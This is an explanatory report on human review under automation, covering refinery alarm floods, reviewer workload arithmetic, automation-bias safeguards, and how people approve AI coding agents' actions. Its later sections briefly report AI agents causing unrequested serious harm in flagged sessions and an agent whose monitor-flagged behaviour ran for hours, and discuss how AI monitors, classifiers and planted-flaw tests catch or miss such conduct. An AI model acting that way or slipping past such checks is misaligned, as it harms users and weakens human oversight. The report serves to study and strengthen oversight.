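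Some faults develop too fast for anyone to respond in time. A reactor may need to be shut down within seconds, and American regulations require its protection system to start automatically. Control systems of this kind include *protections*, which act when a safety-critical value crosses a set limit, and *interlocks*, which block actions that would be dangerous in the plant's current state. Both act without the crew's approval. Bainbridge recommended automatic responses for such fast failures, and they work because engineers can specify in advance which readings require which response.

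Automatic protection helps only if the crew leaves it running when it is needed. An interlock could have stopped the Three Mile Island operators from cutting the emergency flow, but one that never let them cut it would also have prevented them from stopping pumps that had started by mistake. Similarly, the 737 MAX pilots needed to be able to switch off automation that was acting on a false reading. A compromise is to let operators reduce the flow only when the pressure and temperature show that the water is well below its boiling point. The crew can then check whether it is safe to intervene without first working out what has gone wrong.

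## What happens when there is more to review than time allows

Engineers who calculate a time margin usually consider one fault at a time. When several things go wrong together, operators have to divide their time among them and can go an hour without noticing a fault they could have diagnosed in five uninterrupted minutes. In process plants such as oil refineries, the extra work often comes as an *alarm flood*, in which alarms arrive faster than operators can respond to them. Offices that review insurance claims or computer code can fall behind in much the same way, but they have no alarms to show it.

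### Two refinery accidents

In the 11 minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Lightning had started a fire at the refinery, and the storm had disrupted several units. Staff shut most of them down but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The outlet valve of one of its vessels had jammed shut, but the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid filled the vessel, then escaped through the pressure-relief system into pipework that could not handle it. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded, about five hours after the first disturbance.

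*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the number of alarms as only one of several failures. The company had also maintained its instruments badly, the control-room displays gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The false valve reading limited the information operators had, much like the indicator light at Three Mile Island. But with time to think, they might still have worked out that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. The alarms took up that time, and the displays made it harder to compare the two flows.

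The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes an alarm flood in more detail. On the morning of 20 September 2022, a leak forced the Ohio refinery to shut down one unit. The refinery kept running the tower that supplied the unit with naphtha, a light and highly flammable liquid, so the naphtha had to go somewhere else. At 5:41 p.m., with a drum beside the tower overfilling, a control-room operator opened a valve to send naphtha to another part of the refinery. There it filled a second tower and overflowed into the fuel gas drum, which normally held only gas on its way to the furnaces.

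The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The operator did not radio colleagues outside to check the drum until 6:17, just after a second, more urgent alarm. In those seven minutes, 55 alarms had appeared on the console. The colleagues began draining the drum by hand. Two of them, brothers, released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46 and killed them both. Nobody closed the valve feeding the drum until 7:04. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024), staff had instructions to drain the drum "as fast as you guys can", and the brothers may have thought the liquid was a solution of amine, a treatment chemical, in water.

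The console received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours. In the last 75 minutes before the fire, the most frequent was for a high flow into the fuel gas drum from the part of the refinery where the operator had sent the naphtha. At 6:30 it went off 22 times in a minute. Anyone who followed it up might have found the source of the liquid, but the investigators found no evidence that anybody in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily silenced the second tower's two alarms for high liquid level, which is a normal way to deal with repeated alarms but removed another clue.

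Naphtha had reached the same drum through the same valve in 2019, when staff reduced the flow and nobody was hurt. People in this job could therefore find the source, which suggests that the control-room operators in 2022 mainly lacked time. But the refinery had not properly told its operators about the 2019 incident, so some of them may not have known that naphtha could take this route.

The investigators conclude that the flood of alarms contributed to the deaths by causing delays and errors. This is very likely, but it is hard to say how large the effect was, because thousands of alarms are also a sign that the plant had many real problems. The operators would have had to deal with those even if no alarm had sounded.

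### How many alarms are too many

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of companies and universities to which BP belonged, thinks people can handle at most about ten alarms in ten minutes. BP's guidance used the same limit. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) describes 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as "hard to cope with". It considers the operator very likely to stop using the alarm system if there are more than 100.

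| Rate | Alarms in ten minutes | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an alarm flood | 10 | 60 seconds |
| Consortium's threshold for an assessment of the alarms' impact | 50 | 12 seconds |
| EEMUA's threshold for "definitely excessive" | 100 | 6 seconds |
| Toledo, average over nearly 12 hours | 52 | 12 seconds |
| Toledo, worst ten minutes of the night shift before the fire | 281 | 2 seconds |
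| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 | 2.4 seconds |

These counts somewhat exaggerate the work. Between 5:30 and 6:45 at Toledo, 203 different alarms went off, and six produced nearly half of the total. An operator can dismiss the twentieth repetition of an alarm at a glance, though the repetitions can push a new alarm off the screen. The refinery could have prevented many of these repetitions with standard settings, such as a short delay before an alarm sounds again.

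Plants can also meet the usual target and still have dangerous floods. The International Society of Automation (ISA), whose standard much of the industry follows, recommends that a plant spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. That is 7.2 hours a month, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood every month and still meet the target, even if the whole flood fell on one operator's shift. Toledo met the ISA's targets in most months of 2022. On the day of the fire, it was in flood for about 16.5 hours (69% of the day), enough to exceed the monthly limit by itself. But managers who rely on a monthly average learn of a flood too late to help the people on shift.

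### Relying on the operator to respond

The refinery had counted the operator's response to the drum's high-level alarm as a safeguard but had no written procedure for it. In its 2019 hazard review, the refinery judged it reasonable to expect that someone would notice a high level in time, but it considered only the case of a liquid that doesn't burn. It had also identified an automatic control that would have closed the naphtha valve when the second tower got too full, but had not installed it.

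The investigators quote Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, as saying that companies often blame operators for an accident after assuming in the risk assessment that the same operators would act correctly. HSE advises giving every alarm a defined response and enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. The drum's alarm had no defined response, and during the flood of alarms seven minutes passed before anyone began to respond. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended automatic controls against overfilling that do not rely solely on people.

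The refinery's drum now drains automatically to a safer vessel, and the naphtha valve can open no more than 41%, which cuts the possible flow to about a third. A new alarm sounds when the readings from the drum's two level gauges differ by more than 10%, which strongly suggests that the liquid is a hydrocarbon. The first two changes leave operators with less to do, and the alarm gives them information that the brothers did not have.

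The refinery's new owner also rewrote its alarm policy in 2023, but at first measured alarm floods only monthly. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, by December 2024 it was also measuring them daily, and its process control team was reviewing every ten-minute period in which a console exceeded a set number of alarms. The Board accepted this as sufficient.

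The investigators also thought that shutting down the crude oil tower, or circulating its contents without producing anything, would probably have let the operators catch up. Staff at both refineries kept equipment running during the flood, which created new problems for them to diagnose. Even when a crew can't get more people within minutes, it can avoid adding to its work by stopping production.

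### Comparing the work with the time available

Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers can keep up when *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and *C* is the review capacity. For one operator, *C* is ten minutes in every ten-minute period, so the alarm limit of ten implies that each alarm takes about a minute.

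Suppose an office has five reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on cases, for a total of 1,800 minutes. It receives 600 cases a day, and each takes ten minutes to review properly, so reviewing them all would take 6,000 minutes. The *coverage ratio*, *C*/(*VL*), is 30%. The office can review 180 cases properly and leave 420 unreviewed, or it can spend three minutes on each of the 600.

Whether to review some cases properly or all of them briefly depends on how quickly errors become visible. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in ten minutes, properly reviewing 180 of 600 cases, chosen at random, would catch 24% of all errors. Spreading the same time over every case is better only if reviewers can catch more than 24% of errors in three minutes. They probably can if the typical error is a wrong date on the first page, but not if finding the error means reading a medical report that takes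 six minutes. Choosing the 180 cases by risk could catch more errors, though choosing them at random would at least let the office estimate its error rate.

Many offices never make this choice openly. They tell reviewers to check everything, and the time per case shrinks as the number of cases grows. Naito points out that the organisation may then get misleading feedback, because it sees only the errors that reviewers find. Among *V* cases with an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, reviewers find *Vec* errors and miss *Ve*(1 − *c*). If 5% of 600 cases are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they find 24 and miss 6. If the number of cases then doubles and the catch rate falls to 30%, they find 18 and miss 42, so the office records fewer errors than before even though seven times as many get through.

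The best evidence Naito cites for a link between time and quality comes from patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners are presumably among the more capable, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the decline.

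### Why more reviewers may only delay overload

Hiring is the obvious remedy, and in the example above the office would need to go from five reviewers to 17. Naito argues that this does not last if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year and the staff by a fixed number of people. Let the workload after *t* years be *W*₀(1 + *g*)ᵗ and the capacity *C*₀(1 + *at*), where *g* is the yearly growth rate of the work and *a* is the yearly addition to staff as a share of the original number. If *s* = *C*₀/*W*₀ is the initial ratio of capacity to work, overload begins when (1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*). Taking logarithms gives

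*t* ln(1 + *g*) = ln *s* + ln(1 + *at*).

The left side grows linearly and the right side grows ever more slowly, so the work eventually exceeds the capacity whenever *g* is above zero. If an office starts with twice the capacity it needs and its work grows by 30% a year, it runs out of capacity after about 2.6 years if it hires nobody, or about 3.9 years if it adds 10% of its original staff every year.

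Naito concludes that slowing the growth of the work has a different effect from adding capacity. If the work grows 30% a year and the office does no yearly hiring, doubling the staff always adds 2.6 years before overload, while halving the growth rate to 15% multiplies the time left by about 1.9. Doubling the staff therefore delays overload longer when the office has less than about three years left, and halving the growth rate delays it longer when the office has more. Either change only delays overload. To prevent it permanently, the office would have to stop the growth or expand its capacity every year by the same percentage as the work.

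The mathematics is sound, but Naito acknowledges that his model is uncalibrated. He has not estimated the growth rates from the records of any patent office, court or journal. Some places show signs of rapid growth. Japan, for example, received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. But one month is weak evidence of a long-term rate, and no workload can grow by 30% a year indefinitely.

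He also restricts the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, mistakes are very harmful, no mechanical check exists and people remain accountable. A hospital whose staff review AI diagnoses does not fit, because the number of diagnoses depends on the number of patients. Companies that use AI agents don't quite fit either, since they can decide how many agents to run.

The time needed for each output matters as much as the number of outputs. If volume grows by 30% a year and better tools cut the time per case by 23% a year, the workload stays the same. Naito treats such tools as a limited, one-off gain and argues that somebody must check any AI that does the checking. He may be right, but this is an assumption about future tools and does not follow from the mathematics.

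He proposes capping reviewers' hours and rationing what reaches them. An office would estimate how much work each submission would take to review from features that a program can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. A verified person whose submission was unusually large, or exceeded their allowance, would have to wait. The cap protects the quality of each review, but if people keep submitting more than reviewers can handle, the queue grows without limit. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. Applicants would at least know that they were waiting, whereas now they may get a quick review that looks like a full one.

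### Claims and code

The Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim are an extreme case. If a proper review takes five minutes, their coverage ratio was 0.4%. Cigna's defence amounts to a claim that *L* was tiny, because software had already compared the codes and the comparison needed no medical judgement. If so, the doctors' approval added almost nothing, and Cigna could have told patients that a program had decided. If the claims did need medical judgement, the doctors had far too little time. Measuring overload therefore requires first deciding what the review is for.

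Computer code is the clearest case of rapid growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 80% of the code going into its products. For the third quarter, the company reported over 45 times the 2024 level in a securities filing, according to the news site Infobae (2026). The two figures may not count the same things. Suppose that in 2024 a colleague needed half an hour to review what one engineer wrote in a day. Eight times as much code would take four hours to review, and 45 times as much would take more than 22.

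Anthropic's programmers have therefore stopped relying on people to read everything. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes layers of automated checks and AI reviews, with human approval depending on the risk of the change. The team wants to spend less time on manual review without causing more faults in working software. Counting those faults is a reasonable measure of success when they show up quickly, but it can miss security holes, which can go unnoticed for years.

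InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the same team as saying that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which no group of people would have had the patience for. But a person who has to approve a risky change may need to know how it affects the rest of the program. Programmers used to get some of that knowledge by writing and reading the code, and they may lose it without that practice, as Bainbridge predicted of plant operators.

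The problem extends beyond programmers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked, counting only agents that people were directly using. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and checking figures against their sources would take longer. Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies do, so its figures are a poor guide to the average office today, but Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be an early indicator of what will happen elsewhere. Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing, and by monitoring the process more than the individual outputs.

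### Permission requests from AI agents

When Claude Code asks for permission before each step, the user may face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives an earlier figure of 93%. Many people also avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have set up a rule that approves some commands automatically. Almost all of these users have a rule broad enough to allow practically any command.

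The same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission requests and concern what the user wants done, so they are probably more worth reading. But people can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different one, so the rejection rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a special test environment, and they did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An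 automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, since testers don't forget within an hour what a dangerous command is. Some of the fall could also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also doesn't explain why more than four out of five testers approved a dangerous command early on. They may have not read it, not understood it, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. A comparison group that judged the same commands one at a time, without other work, would have shown how many testers could recognise the danger.

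Anthropic makes the product and benefits if people let it run for longer, which is a reason to want an independent repeat of the study. The same caution applies to Amazon's claims. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes a senior security engineer at the company, who says that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions will soon be "doing a poor job". The article also points out that Amazon sells AI agents, which are worth less to customers if a person has to approve every step.

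Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making the classifier the default, so most actions no longer wait for a person's approval. Approval requests resume if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which an agent can do little damage, also reduces the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent is allowed to do.

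### Neglect or justified trust

A regulator who wanted to know whether a review was a token gesture would learn very little from an approval rate of 97% alone. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, barely less than the 100% approved by a reviewer who never reads anything.

Quick approval can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and it takes 30 seconds to check a command properly. A user who checked every command and never missed a dangerous one would spend about 83 hours for each dangerous command stopped. That is worthwhile if the command would have deleted a company's customer records, but not if the worst outcome is a lost afternoon's work. Most users don't know how often their agent does something dangerous, so they can't make this calculation.

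To tell neglect from justified trust, an organisation needs to compare how often reviewers reject wrong outputs with how often they reject right ones. It can measure the first by planting errors and the second by tracking the false override rate on ordinary cases. If Anthropic's testers refused harmless commands about as often as ordinary users refuse requests, which is 3% of the time, they were four to five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. That would mean they were not clicking entirely at random, but they still let through most of the dangerous commands.

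The time reviewers spend on each case can also help, if the organisation looks at more than the average. A reviewer whose trust is justified should pass quickly over a command that lists files and slow down at one that deletes them. One who takes two seconds over each is probably not reading either. A slow review isn't necessarily a careful one, though, because the reviewer may have left the request open while doing something else.

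Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are more relevant than an approval rate because they measure actual damage. But the company looked only at flagged sessions, a model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been working on riskier projects.

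The patent research suggests a better method, which is to compare the same kind of work when reviewers have more or less time. An insurer could randomly vary how many claims its reviewers receive each day, within limits that would not harm patients. A second team could then recheck a random sample of decisions from light and heavy days, without knowing which kind of day each came from. If the decisions from heavy days were just as sound, the reviewers had been right to speed up. If more of them were wrong, the insurer could estimate how many errors another reviewer would prevent.

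## Which safeguards make reviewers catch more errors

An insurer's reviewers may still let errors through when they have enough time, because they rely on the machine's answer or cannot tell that it is wrong. Researchers have tested several other safeguards, including training courses and deliberately planted errors. Most affect how closely reviewers look, and only a few affect which errors they can recognise.

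### Training and warnings

The easiest safeguard is to warn reviewers that the machine makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a similar measure, helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, among possible remedies for automation bias.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that warnings and general training have a poor record. Wrong advice misled Skitka's students even though they knew their aid was fallible, and it misled the physicians in the ChatGPT trial even though they had AI training. That trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. Knowing how often a system errs also has limited use, because a reviewer who knows that it errs in 4% of cases will still correctly expect that any single answer is probably right.

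Teaching reviewers to do the task itself looks more promising. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Such teaching can fill a gap in reviewers' knowledge only if somebody has the knowledge to teach. A hospital can train a junior doctor to see what a senior radiologist sees, but it cannot train either of them to see tumours that only a model can find.

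### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the machine's can compare the two and look again when the answers differ. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing* because they interrupt automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarizes earlier trials, cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do.

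In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians to see an AI system's diagnosis of a skin condition either before or after giving their own. When the system was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they saw its answer first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

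*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a similar result from an experiment with trainee teachers. Participants who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to copy a misleading one. The order mattered mainly when the recommendation was wrong. Participants who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than a group that had no AI.

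Other trials found no benefit. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% on average when AI gave the first opinion, 82% when it gave the second and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The overall score is a weak test of error detection because it combines cases where the advice was wrong with cases where it was sound. The heart-sound experiment is stronger evidence against the method because participants who answered first did no better when the system failed. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

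These results are compatible if judging first reveals disagreements but doesn't resolve them. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment believed that the system was 96% accurate, so they had good reason to defer to it. The method should work best where reviewers know enough to return to the evidence and find out which judgment is right. But if a reviewer needs three minutes to check a recommendation and ten to decide the case from scratch, judging first requires more than three times the staff. An office that cannot afford this could still use the method for its most serious decisions.

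### A warning light for each recommendation

A *behavioural nudge* changes how a choice appears without restricting it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

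Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the participants were trained professionals and the nudge would take only seconds to read. But three of the six recommendations in the trial were wrong. If the whole gain came from those three cases, it averaged about 15 points on each. In a clinic where one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the same gain per wrong recommendation would raise the average score by less than one point, and a few false warnings about correct recommendations could cancel that increase.

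The traffic light directs the physician's attention and also gives the combined opinion of three other models. The trial tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so its results don't show which of them helped. The light may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may make it too, and the light may be green. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

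### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation of how the machine reached its answer helps the reviewer only if it makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. An explanation that points to a line in a claimant's bank statement meets this condition, but one that describes a mole as irregular may not, because the reviewer still has to judge the mole.

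Xu and colleagues compared four kinds of help. Members of the public each judged 12 photographs as showing either a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the participants' unaided judgements.

| Shown with the AI's prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
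|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the areas that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the largest overall gain but left people least able to resist the AI's errors. Compared with the confidence score alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so it improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A company that chose its display by average accuracy would pick the one that most weakened its reviewers as a safeguard. The explanations rarely described features that were absent, but they often mentioned signs of cancer that were only partly present or hard to see.

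The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice did not mislead them and that they did best with a prediction and no explanation. The lead researcher's interpretation, quoted by Columbia DBMI, is that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence.

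Experience plausibly protects people from wrong advice, but the physicians may have seemed resilient partly because they had few correct answers to abandon. Without help, their first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that experience helps, because the students did the same task and deferred more to wrong advice.

As in routing, confidence scores can save reviewers time but do not reveal errors the system made with high confidence. No group in the experiment saw a prediction alone, so the results do not show whether the score itself helped anyone.

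### Clearer records of an AI agent's steps

People who review an agent's work also need to know what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft that tested whether better records help. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used an agent that browses the web and lists its steps.

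In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took longest, and the tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent took the wrong price from a page.

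For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new display with the original one. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 (72.9%) with the original. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

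They did catch errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.64. With only 12 participants, both effects are very uncertain. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

The new display probably did so little to raise the catch rate because its ticks were based on the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. A record can help when it reveals something the reviewer would not otherwise know, such as the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State and so could not get the residents' price. But to find mistakes in the record itself, the reviewer needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the aquarium's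 website.

### Periods of manual work

Regular practice without the machine is meant to keep reviewers from losing their knowledge. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which reactor operators stay active only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take a yearly operating test.

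A rule like this is easier to enforce than general encouragement to practise. The FAA began encouraging airlines to include more manual flying in 2013, but three years later government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

Gan and Gan accept that existing evidence does not isolate the effect of practice on people's later ability to find errors. They model an organisation that balances the cost of practice against the harm from missed errors. As its automatic checker improves, human skill prevents fewer additional errors while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In a simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3% while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. These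 figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, but they show how a careful manager could end up with reviewers who cannot take over when the checker fails.

Retraining after a failure may come too late. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to help, they have to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the skill the job requires to avoid falling below that level before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan therefore suggest basing the amount of practice on how well reviewers detect errors unaided, not on a fixed number of hours.

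### Planted errors

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for many years. The software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and a screener who reports a threat learns at once whether it was planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

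Screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items, so scores on the planted images measure a useful ability. But those scores overstated how well screeners found real items. Screeners caught 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted images, some of which probably looked artificial.

The airport needed roughly 100 planted images per screener to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with the minimum reliability that researchers usually accept. By the last six months it needed 189, because most screeners were scoring so highly that their results hardly differed. The screeners may have become better at the job or come to recognise the images.

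Planted errors may also help reviewers catch real ones, by making errors seem less rare. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. But a quarter of the trials were plants, compared with 2.9% of bags at the airport, so an office should not expect the same gain from a few planted errors a month. Earlier researchers tried simpler measures, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, but people still missed more targets when targets were rare.

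Eye tracking showed that planting targets reduced the share of target trials in which students never looked at the target from 17.8% to 12.5%. It did not significantly change how often they looked at a target and failed to identify it. These students all knew what a T looks like, but a radiologist who does not know that a faint shadow is a tumour can look straight at it and still miss it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, restoring attention helps with self-control but does not provide epistemic access. If a hospital planted such shadows, a low catch rate could reveal this gap in knowledge, but the hospital would then have to teach radiologists to recognise the shadows or find a different check.

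### Errors that nobody thought to plant

In another of the letter experiments, every planted target was of the same kind, and students became better at finding that kind but not the other. Similarly, an insurer that plants wrong dates and duplicate payments will learn how well its reviewers find those errors, but not how they handle a model that misreads an unusual diagnosis. The planted errors may even draw reviewers' attention away from such misreadings.

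*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this gap by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. Suppose the machine errs in 5% of cases and reviewers miss 10% of planted errors. The organisation would expect 0.5% of all cases to contain an uncaught error. If reviewers miss 40% of the machine's own errors, the ratio is 4 and the true figure is 2%. To calculate the ratio, the organisation needs a set of real errors, which it can get only by investigating past cases or waiting for their outcomes.

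*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments have AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, throughout the work of their AI agents. The companies would report the share of flaws that got past both their automatic monitors and their human reviewers. American clinical laboratories similarly have to analyze samples without being told the correct results. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, has planted failures to test the monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

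The proposed figure would measure how much the whole arrangement misses, but would show little about the reviewers' skill. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50, so a planted flaw would rarely reach a reviewer. To measure reviewers' skill, the company would also have to give them flawed transcripts directly. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test, so their results would probably be better than in ordinary work.

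### Indicators and how they mislead

A catch rate on planted errors should be reported with a false override rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. The airport data had no usable record of false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not tell whether high scorers were better at recognising threats or just more willing to press the button. An organisation can combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, *d*′. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases estimates *d*′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At a false override rate of 5%, a reviewer who catches half of all errors has a *d*′ of about 1.6, and one who catches 90% has a *d*′ of about 2.9. A test of this size is easily large enough to distinguish those two reviewers, but probably too small to detect a slight decline from one month to the next.

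Managers can also compare the time reviewers spend with the time they need, but totals may hide a shortage on difficult cases. Suppose 90 cases need two minutes each and ten need 20 minutes each, or 380 minutes in total. A reviewer who spends 3.8 minutes on every case matches that total but gives each difficult case less than a fifth of the time it needs. Even spending the time needed on every case would not show that the reviewer knew what to look for.

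For live monitoring, the organisation should measure the time until someone stops the harm, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company did not stop the run for another two and a half hours, a delay that would not show up in a report on how quickly reviews began.

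The override rate is more informative when the organisation knows how often the machine is wrong. If the machine errs in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers change only ten, they have caught at most 20% of the errors. An override rate that matches the error rate proves much less, because reviewers who change 50 cases might have corrected 20 errors and changed 30 correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving 60 wrong decisions instead of 50. The comparison also goes out of date if the machine or its work changes and nobody measures the error rate again. If the machine now errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, reviewers who change 50 will still match the old error rate but miss at least half of the errors.

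## Whether a human reviewer lowers the error rate

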